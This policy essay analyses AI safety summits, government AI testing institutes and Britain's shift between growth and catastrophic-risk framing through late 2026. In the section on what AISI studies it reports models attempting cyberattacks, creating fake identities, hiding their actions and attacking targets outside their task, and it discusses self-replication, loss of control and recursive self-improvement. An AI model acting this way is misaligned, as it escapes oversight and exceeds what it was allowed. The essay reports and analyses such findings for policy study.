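| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Weapons and evasion of oversight described in detail | Support for adoption in industry | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work out thresholds for severe risk |
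| Paris, 2025 | Not mentioned | Benefits depend on trust and safety | About 60 countries and the EU, without the US and UK | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Not mentioned | Wide adoption drives development | 87 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | Voluntary guidelines and shared tools |

*AI summitry growth beats safety*, from CEPA, another American think tank, points out that the New Delhi declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety". CEPA describes no method beyond looking for the words, which anyone can repeat. "Risk" appears about twenty times each in the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, once in the Paris text, and never in the New Delhi declaration.

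Counting uses of a word can mislead, because a government may describe an old worry in new words, as Britain did when it renamed AISI. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* describes the New Delhi declaration as cautious on safety risks, based on a sentence about "potential security aspects". But that sentence is vague enough to refer to ordinary cybersecurity problems such as stolen passwords. The word "safety" also seems to have been removed deliberately. The consultancy DGA Group reports in *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* (2026) that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" was renamed, and the declaration lists a collection of testing tools and good practice as the "Trusted AI Commons".

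The companies also promised less than before. IAPS reports that in New Delhi developers committed to sharing anonymised information about how people use AI and to improving testing in different languages and settings. Both could help adoption, especially in countries whose languages AI handles badly, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

One reason summits have moved from safety to the spread of AI is that most countries don't build frontier models and worry more about missing out on them than about their dangers. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* attributes the move partly to the fear that high costs, regulation and ill-suited products will shut much of the world out. Another reason is that governments sign vague promises more readily. CEPA thinks the New Delhi declaration attracted so many governments because it created no firm expectations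 about testing, disclosure or liability.

The G7 group of wealthy democracies moved in the same direction, so the hosts' choice of theme doesn't fully explain the change. According to Lawfare, G7 leaders dropped earlier references to deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological threats, and worried instead about power grids and about people or countries missing the technological revolution.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

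Vance told the Paris summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but said that when large companies ask for safety regulation, governments should check whether it mainly protects those companies from competition. CEPA reports that he also criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against cooperating with China.

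Vance rejected the argument that safety makes growth possible, as well as the Paris statement, because he thought growth depended on building things rather than on winning people's trust. The British surveys give him some support, since more firms lack a use for AI than lack trust in it. Data centres in England have also waited years for electricity, which supports his emphasis on building. But in his speech he didn't answer the case for preventing a catastrophe.

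Britain rejected the statement for a different reason. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that its government cited the "national interest". A spokesperson added that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. If that was the real reason, Britain rejected the statement because it contained too little about serious danger, which fits what Kyle said in Munich three days later.

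A year later, both Britain and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about serious danger. If Britain refused to sign in Paris because the text lacked security content, it should have refused again. It may have decided that a weak text was better than isolation, or it may have cared more about staying close to Washington than it admitted, but two summits are too few to tell.

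In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the UK minister for AI wrote that a shared understanding of AI's capabilities would "build trust" and "enable adoption", and that he looked forward to seeing the report presented in New Delhi. The report discusses biological weapons and loss of control at length, but the governments that met in New Delhi did not mention the report in their declaration.

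The American position had changed as well. IAPS reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the US delegation, told the New Delhi summit that distrust and uncertainty about regulation were limiting the adoption of AI. The European Commission had written something similar in 2020, but had concluded that Europe needed a general law on AI. Kratsios wanted a national framework with separate rules for particular sectors and uses, and rejected global governance of AI altogether. Even an administration hostile to safety rules could accept that distrust holds back adoption, because accepting this didn't commit it to any particular remedy.

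### The network that dropped "safety"

The Seoul summit also produced a plan for government institutes to work together. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU called safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". They proposed to share information about models and their risks, monitor accidents and other harms, and exchange or jointly develop evaluations. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the result as an agreement to launch an international network of safety institutes.

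The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told the delegates that safety led to trust and trust to adoption, as Kelly had argued earlier that year. For the members' first joint exercise, specialists from several institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, on its general knowledge, command of several languages and tendency to make things up. In 2025 the members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and skill at cyberattacks.

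In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. By then two of the most important members, the British and American institutes, had removed "safety" from their own names, so the group's old name no longer described them.

The new name fits the joint tests at least as well as the old one did. The tests also turned to more serious harms, since an agent that can break into computers is more dangerous than a chatbot that gets facts wrong. But the Seoul plan also included monitoring accidents and sharing information about risks, and a network devoted to measurement has less obvious reason to do either.

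Joint measurement can help growth even if it doesn't change what anyone thinks of AI. Suppose a company sells a model in ten countries, each of which wants its own £1 million safety test. If the institutes agree on one test that all ten accept, the company saves £9 million and the countries lose nothing, provided the common test is as good as the separate ones. This is a good economic reason for governments to keep the network. But it isn't a reason to act when a model fails the test, and the members have never agreed on what should happen then.

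### The United States

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that for too long people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet he kept the institute's work on national security. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. He did not list loss of control among these risks. Lutnick also wanted CAISI to serve as the industry's main contact in the federal government, assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

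A month later, the White House came closer to that subject in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan says developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It therefore recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with help from CAISI. It justifies evaluation as a way to measure how reliable AI is in regulated industries, and recommends that the government test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. It also attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to distrust.

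This is the growth argument with the armed forces as the customer, and it fits the research on loss of control unusually well. A general can't use a weapon that might ignore orders, whereas an energy supplier can insure itself against wrong refunds. A military buyer therefore has its own reason to pay for research on whether AI systems obey. But an army wants to know that its own systems obey, and may care less whether a rival company's chatbot would help a terrorist. The plan set no budget for the research.

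In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on these models were about twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The finding was useful to buyers, and it also helped promote American companies. An institute has less reason to publish a similar result about an American model if its minister wants it to promote national industry.

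Trump has been less supportive of safeguards than his Action Plan would suggest. In September 2026, Axios reported that he had rejected guardrails for AI, saying that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. If the audits are rigorous and the companies publish the results, buyers and the public could learn something useful from them, but a company that fails its audit can still release its model.

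By October, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the new name doesn't mean the centre has begun to study the superintelligence that safety advocates fear.

CAISSI is small and unstable. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

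The White House has meanwhile taken closer control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described an informal arrangement in which the centre's officials reported to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a president may be more willing to fund tests if he controls the results.

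Usefulness to industry and defence probably helped the US AI testing institute survive. Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025 but kept the institute Biden had founded, and CNA reports that it has a part in the administration's system for testing frontier models before release. OpenAI has asked politicians to give the institute more money and support, which suggests that the company sees some benefit in its work.

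The centre was useful, but it did not get a large budget, stable leadership or the freedom to publish. The freedom to publish matters most for the growth argument, because ordinary buyers, unlike the Pentagon, can't act on a secret report. Testing for officials can therefore continue even if testing that might reassure the public stops.

Congress may change this. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill before the Democrats took over in January. The bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which is ten times its present budget and more than AISI receives.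 If it passes, the centre could become the best-funded government institute for testing AI, with the backing of politicians who want light regulation.

Democrats want tougher rules. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their own successors. In November, more than two dozen members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which hopes to reduce the dangers without giving up American leadership.

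### South Korea, Singapore and Australia

South Korea wrote the growth argument into the title of a law, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust, which took effect in January 2026. The law supports the AI industry with money, data and training. It also requires developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for dealing with accidents, if the model is among those that take the most computing power to train. A company that defies a ministry's order to correct a violation faces a fine of at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

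South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, tests models and studies their risks. Its first director described it as a partner that would help Korean companies compete abroad, not as a regulator. The ministry has the legal power to give companies orders, which lets the institute stay on good terms with the companies whose models it needs to see.

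Singapore has no general AI law. Its national AI strategy of December 2023 calls for a trusted environment that protects users and leaves room for innovation, and the government has focused mostly on voluntary testing. In 2022 it released AI Verify, a set of tools for checking AI systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. In 2025 it ran a pilot that paired companies using AI with specialists who tested their products. Singapore's AI safety institute, based at a university, does research and evaluation but can't order companies to do anything. The product tests can reassure buyers, but they reveal little about catastrophic risk.

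The Australian government used the growth argument to justify proposing binding rules on AI, then dropped the proposal. In January 2024 it wrote that low public trust in AI "acts as a handbrake on business adoption". That September it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, including testing and human oversight. In December 2025, under a new minister, the government dropped the proposed guardrails in its National AI Plan and chose to rely on existing laws, while promising to spread the benefits of AI and keep Australians safe. It also gave about A$30 million to a new AI Safety Institute, which monitors and tests advanced AI and advises regulators but has no enforcement powers.

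Nothing suggests that Australians had begun to trust AI in the meantime, so by the government's earlier reasoning, distrust was still holding back adoption. But ministers had come to see rules as the greater obstacle. The growth argument could not prevent this change of mind, because it based the case for guardrails on a guess about what businesses would do.

At these summits and in these countries, politicians who promoted growth also readily supported more testing. Ministers in Seoul promised in a single document to work together on evaluations and adoption, Australia founded an institute while it courted investment, and American Republicans who want light regulation may multiply their centre's budget by ten. Governments were much less willing to keep promises that could stop a product. The Paris summit dropped the Seoul thresholds, and Australia replaced its promised guardrails with an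 institute that can only advise. South Korea is the main exception, though its fines are too small to worry a large company.

The talk of growth may not be why governments dropped their detailed promises about catastrophic risk in Paris. Between the Seoul and Paris summits, American voters replaced a president who had founded a safety institute with one who wanted fewer rules, and many governments had reason to adjust. Ministers in Seoul had made those promises while also promoting growth, so the two can go together. But the governments that dropped the promises could still write that AI's benefits depended on safety, because that statement did not commit them to finding out how much risk was too much.

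## Whether catastrophic risk stayed on the British agenda

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, who had become Britain's prime minister that July, told members of Parliament that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it. Twenty-one months earlier, when Peter Kyle renamed AISI, the government had promised that the institute would help the economy grow. Such promises may have weakened the government's concern with catastrophic risk, or sustained it until a prime minister was ready to act.

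### Three tests for dilution

The claim that Britain diluted its concern with catastrophic risk could mean that the government narrowed the scope of its work, gave the work a lower priority or demanded less of companies.

The scope of Britain's work on catastrophic risk narrows when the government stops working on one of the catastrophic risks it used to study. We can test for this by comparing the subjects AISI studied in 2023 with those it studies now. Leaving out bias made the institute's remit smaller, but it doesn't count as diluting the work on catastrophic risk, because biased software can do serious harm without causing a catastrophe.

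A risk loses priority when it stays on the agenda but gets less money, fewer staff or less of ministers' time. It can also lose priority without any cut, if the danger grows faster than the budget.

A government weakens its demands on AI companies when it replaces a law, or a promised law, with advice. Whether this happened in Britain depends on the starting point. Sunak said in 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, so there was no law to weaken. Labour promised one in 2024, so offering only advice after that would count as weakening.

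### What AISI still studies

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a paper on the risks of frontier AI. According to City AM's *No10*, officials wrote that they had too little evidence to rule out an "existential threat" from future AI, but considered one highly unlikely because an AI system would have to outpace the measures against it and avoid being switched off. Days later, the government founded AISI with both safety and security in its scope.

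The AI Security Institute (AISI) still tests models for the skills they would need to escape control, including the ability to copy themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, also covers tests of simplified AI research, because a model that could do actual AI research might greatly speed up AI development.

By 2026, AISI's testers were finding that models did harmful things without being told to. Eastern Eye reports that models attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid their actions. In September, The Next Web described AISI's simulated tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Customers would only use Astra with those safeguards on, so the result is evidence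 about what the model tends to do if the safeguards fail.

Judged by the scope of its agenda, Britain did not dilute its concern with catastrophic risk. But the AI Security Institute does not publish all of its methods and objectives, because the work is sensitive. Outsiders can see that loss of control is still on the agenda, but not how many people work on it.

### Money, staff and ministers' time

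Sunak's government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI. The institute now has £66 million a year, and in September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson called it the best-funded body of its kind in the world, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The claim is plausible, since the institute's American counterpart gets about an eighth as much.

In October the government put AISI's technical staff at "over a hundred", similar to the institute's own figure of more than 100. Both figures could describe a team of 105 or 190, so they can't show whether the team has grown.

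The Budget in November provided another £500 million, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the money is for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If a tenth of it went to testing over two years, that would add £25 million a year to AISI's £66 million. If nearly all of it went to hospitals and councils, AISI might get almost nothing.

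AISI's task is also growing quickly. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and more than fivefold at the second. Task length doesn't directly measure danger, and AISI doesn't need five times the staff to test a model that can work five times as long, but a budget that rose by 10% a year would probably fall behind.

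Ministers now spend more time on the subject. In April 2026, before Burnham took office, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to business leaders that AI was becoming able to find software weaknesses that only a few experts could find before. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), was about attacks on companies, and its warning did not depend on believing that humans could lose control of AI. Burnham went further by giving Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table and announcing in November a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself.

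Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. An American testing centre with strong technical staff had much less influence on its own government's decisions. Catastrophic risk has risen on the British agenda, at least in ministers' attention. The public figures don't show whether spending on it has risen too.

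### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI's voluntary agreements with companies have produced useful work. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September.

The same month, however, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about it in the House of Commons. According to LBC, Burnham answered that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer. The Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to "collaborate closely" with Anthropic. Neither reply settles whether Anthropic withheld the model.

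If the report was right, AISI had no legal power to obtain the model. That is a serious weakness even if Anthropic had a good reason to refuse, because the companies with the strongest incentive to refuse are those that suspect their models will fail a test. AISI also has to consider whether a harsh public report about one model might lead the company to withhold the next one. Nothing suggests that AISI has softened a report for this reason, but a legal right of access would remove the temptation.

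Companies have reasons to cooperate with AISI. It finds faults that their own staff miss, and it can draw on government expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that companies can't hire. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, October 2026) describes AISI's position as a "delicate path" between keeping Britain in touch with the leading developers and answering louder calls for regulation.

### The missing AI bill

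Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList. The new government repeated the aim in its first King's Speech that July, and in January 2025 it promised a consultation. The following month, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. By December 2025 there was still no bill, which a Labour parliamentarian writing in LabourList attributed to "competing priorities".

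Pressure for a law grew during 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, a letter published on the UK Parliament committees' website asked whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient, and what incidents companies had to report. It also raised concern that Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, had taken a global lobbying job. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI update a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI.

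The government had also said in January 2025 that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, treats that plan as a step towards a regulator that would license frontier developers and prohibit dangerous abilities such as unauthorised self-replication. But a statutory body can be purely advisory. Britain's Climate Change Committee, for example, has existed in law since 2008 and can't order anyone to cut emissions. Similar status would make AISI harder for ministers to abolish, but a company could still refuse to hand over a model.

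By the third test, Britain diluted its concern relative to Labour's 2024 promise. But its demands have hardly changed since 2023, and it still relies on voluntary testing.

### Narayan puts public safety first

Narayan (2026) explained the government's approach in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, at Imperial College London on 12 October. He began with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, he said, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, so in 1833 the government appointed four factory inspectors. He concluded that when technology changes the balance of power, government has to "protect those who bear the costs".

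The case for protecting people from harms that buyers and sellers impose on others doesn't depend on the growth argument. Children lost fingers in the mills' machines, but the injuries gave customers no reason to stop buying cloth.

The history supports a law more strongly than he acknowledged. Britain already had factory laws when it appointed four inspectors in 1833, and they could enter any working mill, make rules and punish owners who broke them. AISI has far more expertise than they had, but as of 2026 it has no right of entry and no law behind its inspections.

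Narayan called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority". He promised to use every power available and to legislate "wherever necessary", but said the government would not rely on law alone. This promise commits him to very little until someone decides what is necessary, and it is weaker than the manifesto's earlier position that binding rules were necessary. More immediately, he planned for AISI to help shape international technical standards, and AISI published a first list of areas for progress that afternoon.

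He had described AISI's purpose differently ten months earlier. When the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, he said it would help Britain unlock AI's benefits "for growth, better public services and national renewal" while keeping trust and safety central. He was quoted in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, in which officials also stressed that the *Trends Report* was not meant to make policy recommendations.

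### The letter of 29 November

Seven weeks after Narayan's speech, AISI's two directors sent the prime minister a four-page warning about the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human help (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The government published the letter the next day, and AISI published an article alongside it explaining the subject.

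The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a feedback loop in which better AI can do more AI research, and that research produces better AI. AI agents already write code and run experiments for the companies that make them, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. The worry is that new abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, could arrive faster than anyone can measure them and test safeguards. Each generation of AI also has more influence over the next as AI does more of the work.

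The Russian business publication Inc. Russia reported that the directors relied on three years of AISI's testing, along with figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research. At OpenAI, each researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

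No company had yet automated the whole process, but the directors thought partial automation was dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. A mistake that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

The directors wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A German summary, HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, adds that they knew of no method that could fully ensure models always act as their developers intend.

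They were much less certain about what would happen next. Inc. Russia reports that they thought progress could accelerate substantially as early as 2027, but did not know when or by how much. A shortage of computing power or new training data might slow it, as might AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of the figures came from developers' own assessments. A company selling shares or subscriptions has reason to make its AI look productive, and six days of agents' work may be worth much less than six days of a researcher's.

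The directors warned that companies now use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. AISI's agreements centre on testing models before public release. If a model helps to build its successor in February and is released in July, a test in June comes too late to stop it from passing on a mistake. AISI would need access during development to catch the mistake in time.

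The directors planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks. These would cover monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research and managing risk. In the same letter, the directors noted that developers set their own limits on acceptable danger and that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to them. The standards could give outsiders something to check against, but a developer could decline to adopt them.

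### Burnham's guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham used the letter the next day before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read out AISI's conclusion, including the words "though remain highly uncertain", and said the world was near a tipping point. He also said that it wasn't "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

He proposed four international guardrails, which Downing Street set out as follows:

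1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail is the most demanding. If AISI's directors are right that nobody can fully guarantee a model's behaviour, no developer can completely meet it. Read strictly, it would prevent companies from building much more capable systems until researchers can provide that guarantee. Downing Street did not say whether Burnham meant that, or what should happen to a developer who fails to meet it.

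The second and third guardrails are achievable now, and a law could require both. Instead, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. In Downing Street's account of the same statement, the government also promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. Britain would therefore place binding duties on the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack while only asking AI developers to report incidents quickly.

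Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would give ministers only limited leverage over American companies, because Britain is a small part of the world market and a developer that disliked the condition could release its models there late or not at all.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit Britain will host in November 2027. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. Before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, AISI will publish details of international standards for discussion, and other countries will be able to use its expertise.

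Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to prevent a loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's position with that of Trump, who has dismissed international guardrails. Burnham may therefore have to choose between a specific text and American support. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it did not mention catastrophic risk.

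### Where the talk of growth went

Growth did not disappear from ministers' statements in autumn 2026, but they used it differently.

| Date | Source | Growth or adoption | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AISI's founding paper | Safer AI will increase adoption | AISI will reduce surprise from rapid advances |
| February 2025 | Kyle | Impossible without reducing AI's risks | Businesses use only what they trust |
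| December 2025 | Narayan | A benefit to unlock | Goes together with trust |
| October 2026 | Narayan | AI can make businesses more productive | A non-negotiable priority |
| November 2026 | Burnham | AI can create jobs and drive growth | Humans must always keep control |

In 2025 Kyle presented growth as a reason for safety work. Burnham presented growth as one of AI's benefits, but said elected governments had to shape AI's future. A person could accept his case for human control and still believe that safety would slow Britain's growth somewhat.

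Two traces of the older argument remain. Burnham's new Cabinet committee is supposed to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage it safely, so its members could still spend most of their time on adoption. The fourth guardrail also has public confidence as a goal.

### Did the talk of growth protect AISI?

A defender of the growth argument could argue that it kept catastrophic risk on the British agenda. On this account, Labour came to power in 2024 wanting growth above all, and inherited AISI, which a Conservative prime minister had founded to study frightening and uncertain risks. Letting it shrink would have been the easiest decision. Because ministers believed that safety would help adoption, Clifford recommended expanding AISI, Kyle kept its work on loss of control, and companies went on sharing their models and data. When AI began to speed up its own development, Britain had people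 who had measured AI's abilities for three years and could advise the prime minister within days.

The letter is good evidence for the last part of this story. AISI had compared several generations of models, which a newly formed team could not have done, and had received internal figures that companies might not have given to a body they distrusted. Its directors also told the prime minister that existing safety techniques might not be good enough, which the companies had a commercial reason to play down.

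The evidence that the growth argument protected the institute is much weaker. Clifford defended AISI mainly on the grounds that it gave Britain influence abroad, and used the argument about trust and adoption to defend the assurance industry. AISI also had the protection of the national security services, which didn't depend on the growth argument. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025, and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle's renaming of the institute tied it to national security as much as to growth. A chancellor looking for savings might have spared it for its national security role alone.

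### Did it delay a law?

A critic could interpret the same events differently. The growth argument let ministers say that safety and growth went together and so avoid choosing between them. They could point to AISI when asked about danger, and assure investors that its tests wouldn't keep a product off the market. Companies were happy to support an institute that found faults in their products for free and couldn't stop a release. The promised law was delayed year after year, and when the warning came, the prime minister could only ask companies to cooperate.

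During the delay of nearly 29 months between Labour's election and Burnham's statement, the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete would have grown about twelvefold, even at the slower rate of doubling every eight months. If Parliament had passed a law in 2025 giving AISI access to models and requiring companies to report incidents, the institute might have had better evidence than the developers' own figures.

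An early law could also have missed the problem. In 2025 legislators would probably have focused on testing models before release, but the directors' letter is largely about what companies do with models they haven't released. Parliament could have amended the law, but that might have taken another two years. Most frontier developers are American, and Britain can't force a company to hand over a model that it keeps in California and never sells in Britain.

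It is also doubtful that the growth argument caused the delay. The Guardian's account of 2025 suggests that the cause was concern about Washington. Ministers would have worried about angering Trump or driving away investment even if they had never heard that safety leads to adoption. The growth argument may have made the delay easier to defend, but that is less serious than causing it. The critic can show with confidence that the argument did not produce a law, although ministers repeated it for more than two years.

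### What else could explain Burnham's statement

Burnham might have made much the same statement whatever earlier ministers had said about growth. AI's abilities were increasing quickly, and the leading companies were publishing some of the evidence. Anthropic had announced its figure of 26% in September, so a prime minister could have learned it from the press. AISI could add an independent judgement of what such figures meant for safety.

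Incidents probably had an influence too. The attack on Hugging Face showed politicians that AI agents could do serious damage without orders. In the week before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that AI had assisted more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But investigators did not yet know who was responsible. The attack on the department explains the promises about cyber defence better than the demand for human control, because criminals using AI to attack a ministry pose a different danger from AI that builds its successors.

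In September an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the industry's race to build superintelligence. Burnham faced questions in the Commons about the dangers the same day. Darren Jones, a former minister, responded by calling for a treaty. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in PoliticsHome, went further, partly on the grounds that even the creators of advanced AI might not be able to control it.

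Prime Minister Burnham spoke to two developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, on Saturday, 28 November, the day before the date on AISI's letter. He addressed the committee on Monday. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay the same day, in an essay with a five-part plan for AI legislation, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*. Narayan had already said in October that AI would be a central focus of the G20 presidency, so the letter can't have caused that. But AISI's staff talk to ministers in private, and may have influenced both decisions before the letter.

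The remaining possible cause is the new prime minister, Burnham, who promoted Narayan within two months of taking office and chose AI as the main subject of his G20 presidency. He told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since July, so events may have changed his priorities as much as his arrival changed the government's. Trump saw the same advances and incidents and heard many of the same warnings but rejected guardrails, so these worldwide causes were evidently not enough by themselves to make a leader act. We can't tell from this comparison whether Britain differed because of Burnham or because of AISI, since the United States lacked both a leader like him and an institute that influential.

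### Evidence that could decide between the two accounts

The papers from the 2025 spending review, in which departments had to justify their requests for money to the Treasury, would be the best test of whether the growth argument protected AISI. If officials defended AISI by forecasting more adoption, and this led the Treasury to drop a planned cut, the defender's account would look much stronger. If they cited terrorism and cyberattacks instead, the talk of growth was probably meant for press releases. Papers from the team that worked on the AI bill could test the critic's account. A note advising ministers that AISI's voluntary tests made a law unnecessary would support it, while one advising them to wait for Washington would count against it.

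The government normally keeps such papers closed for 20 years. Parliamentary committees can question officials much sooner, but serving civil servants speak for their ministers, so people who have left may be more candid. A committee could ask AISI's directors which models they had asked to test and when they received them. It could also ask whether they had given ministers a similar warning before, and what happened to it. If ministers had ignored an earlier warning, that would suggest the institute's survival mattered less than having a prime minister who would listen.

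Comparing Britain with other countries would be quicker. If leaders of countries with small or new institutes, such as Australia, issue similar warnings during 2027, then advances in AI and the developers' own statements probably explain more than AISI does. If Britain remains unusual, its institute or its prime minister deserves more of the credit.

The government's legislative programme will also help test the critic's account. If the growth argument held back a law, ministers who no longer depend on it should find one easier to introduce. A bill in the next King's Speech giving AISI a right of access to unreleased models would fit that account. If ministers keep asking companies for voluntary cooperation, even after a prime minister's warning about loss of control, the obstacle was probably something else, such as fear of losing investment or of a quarrel with Washington.
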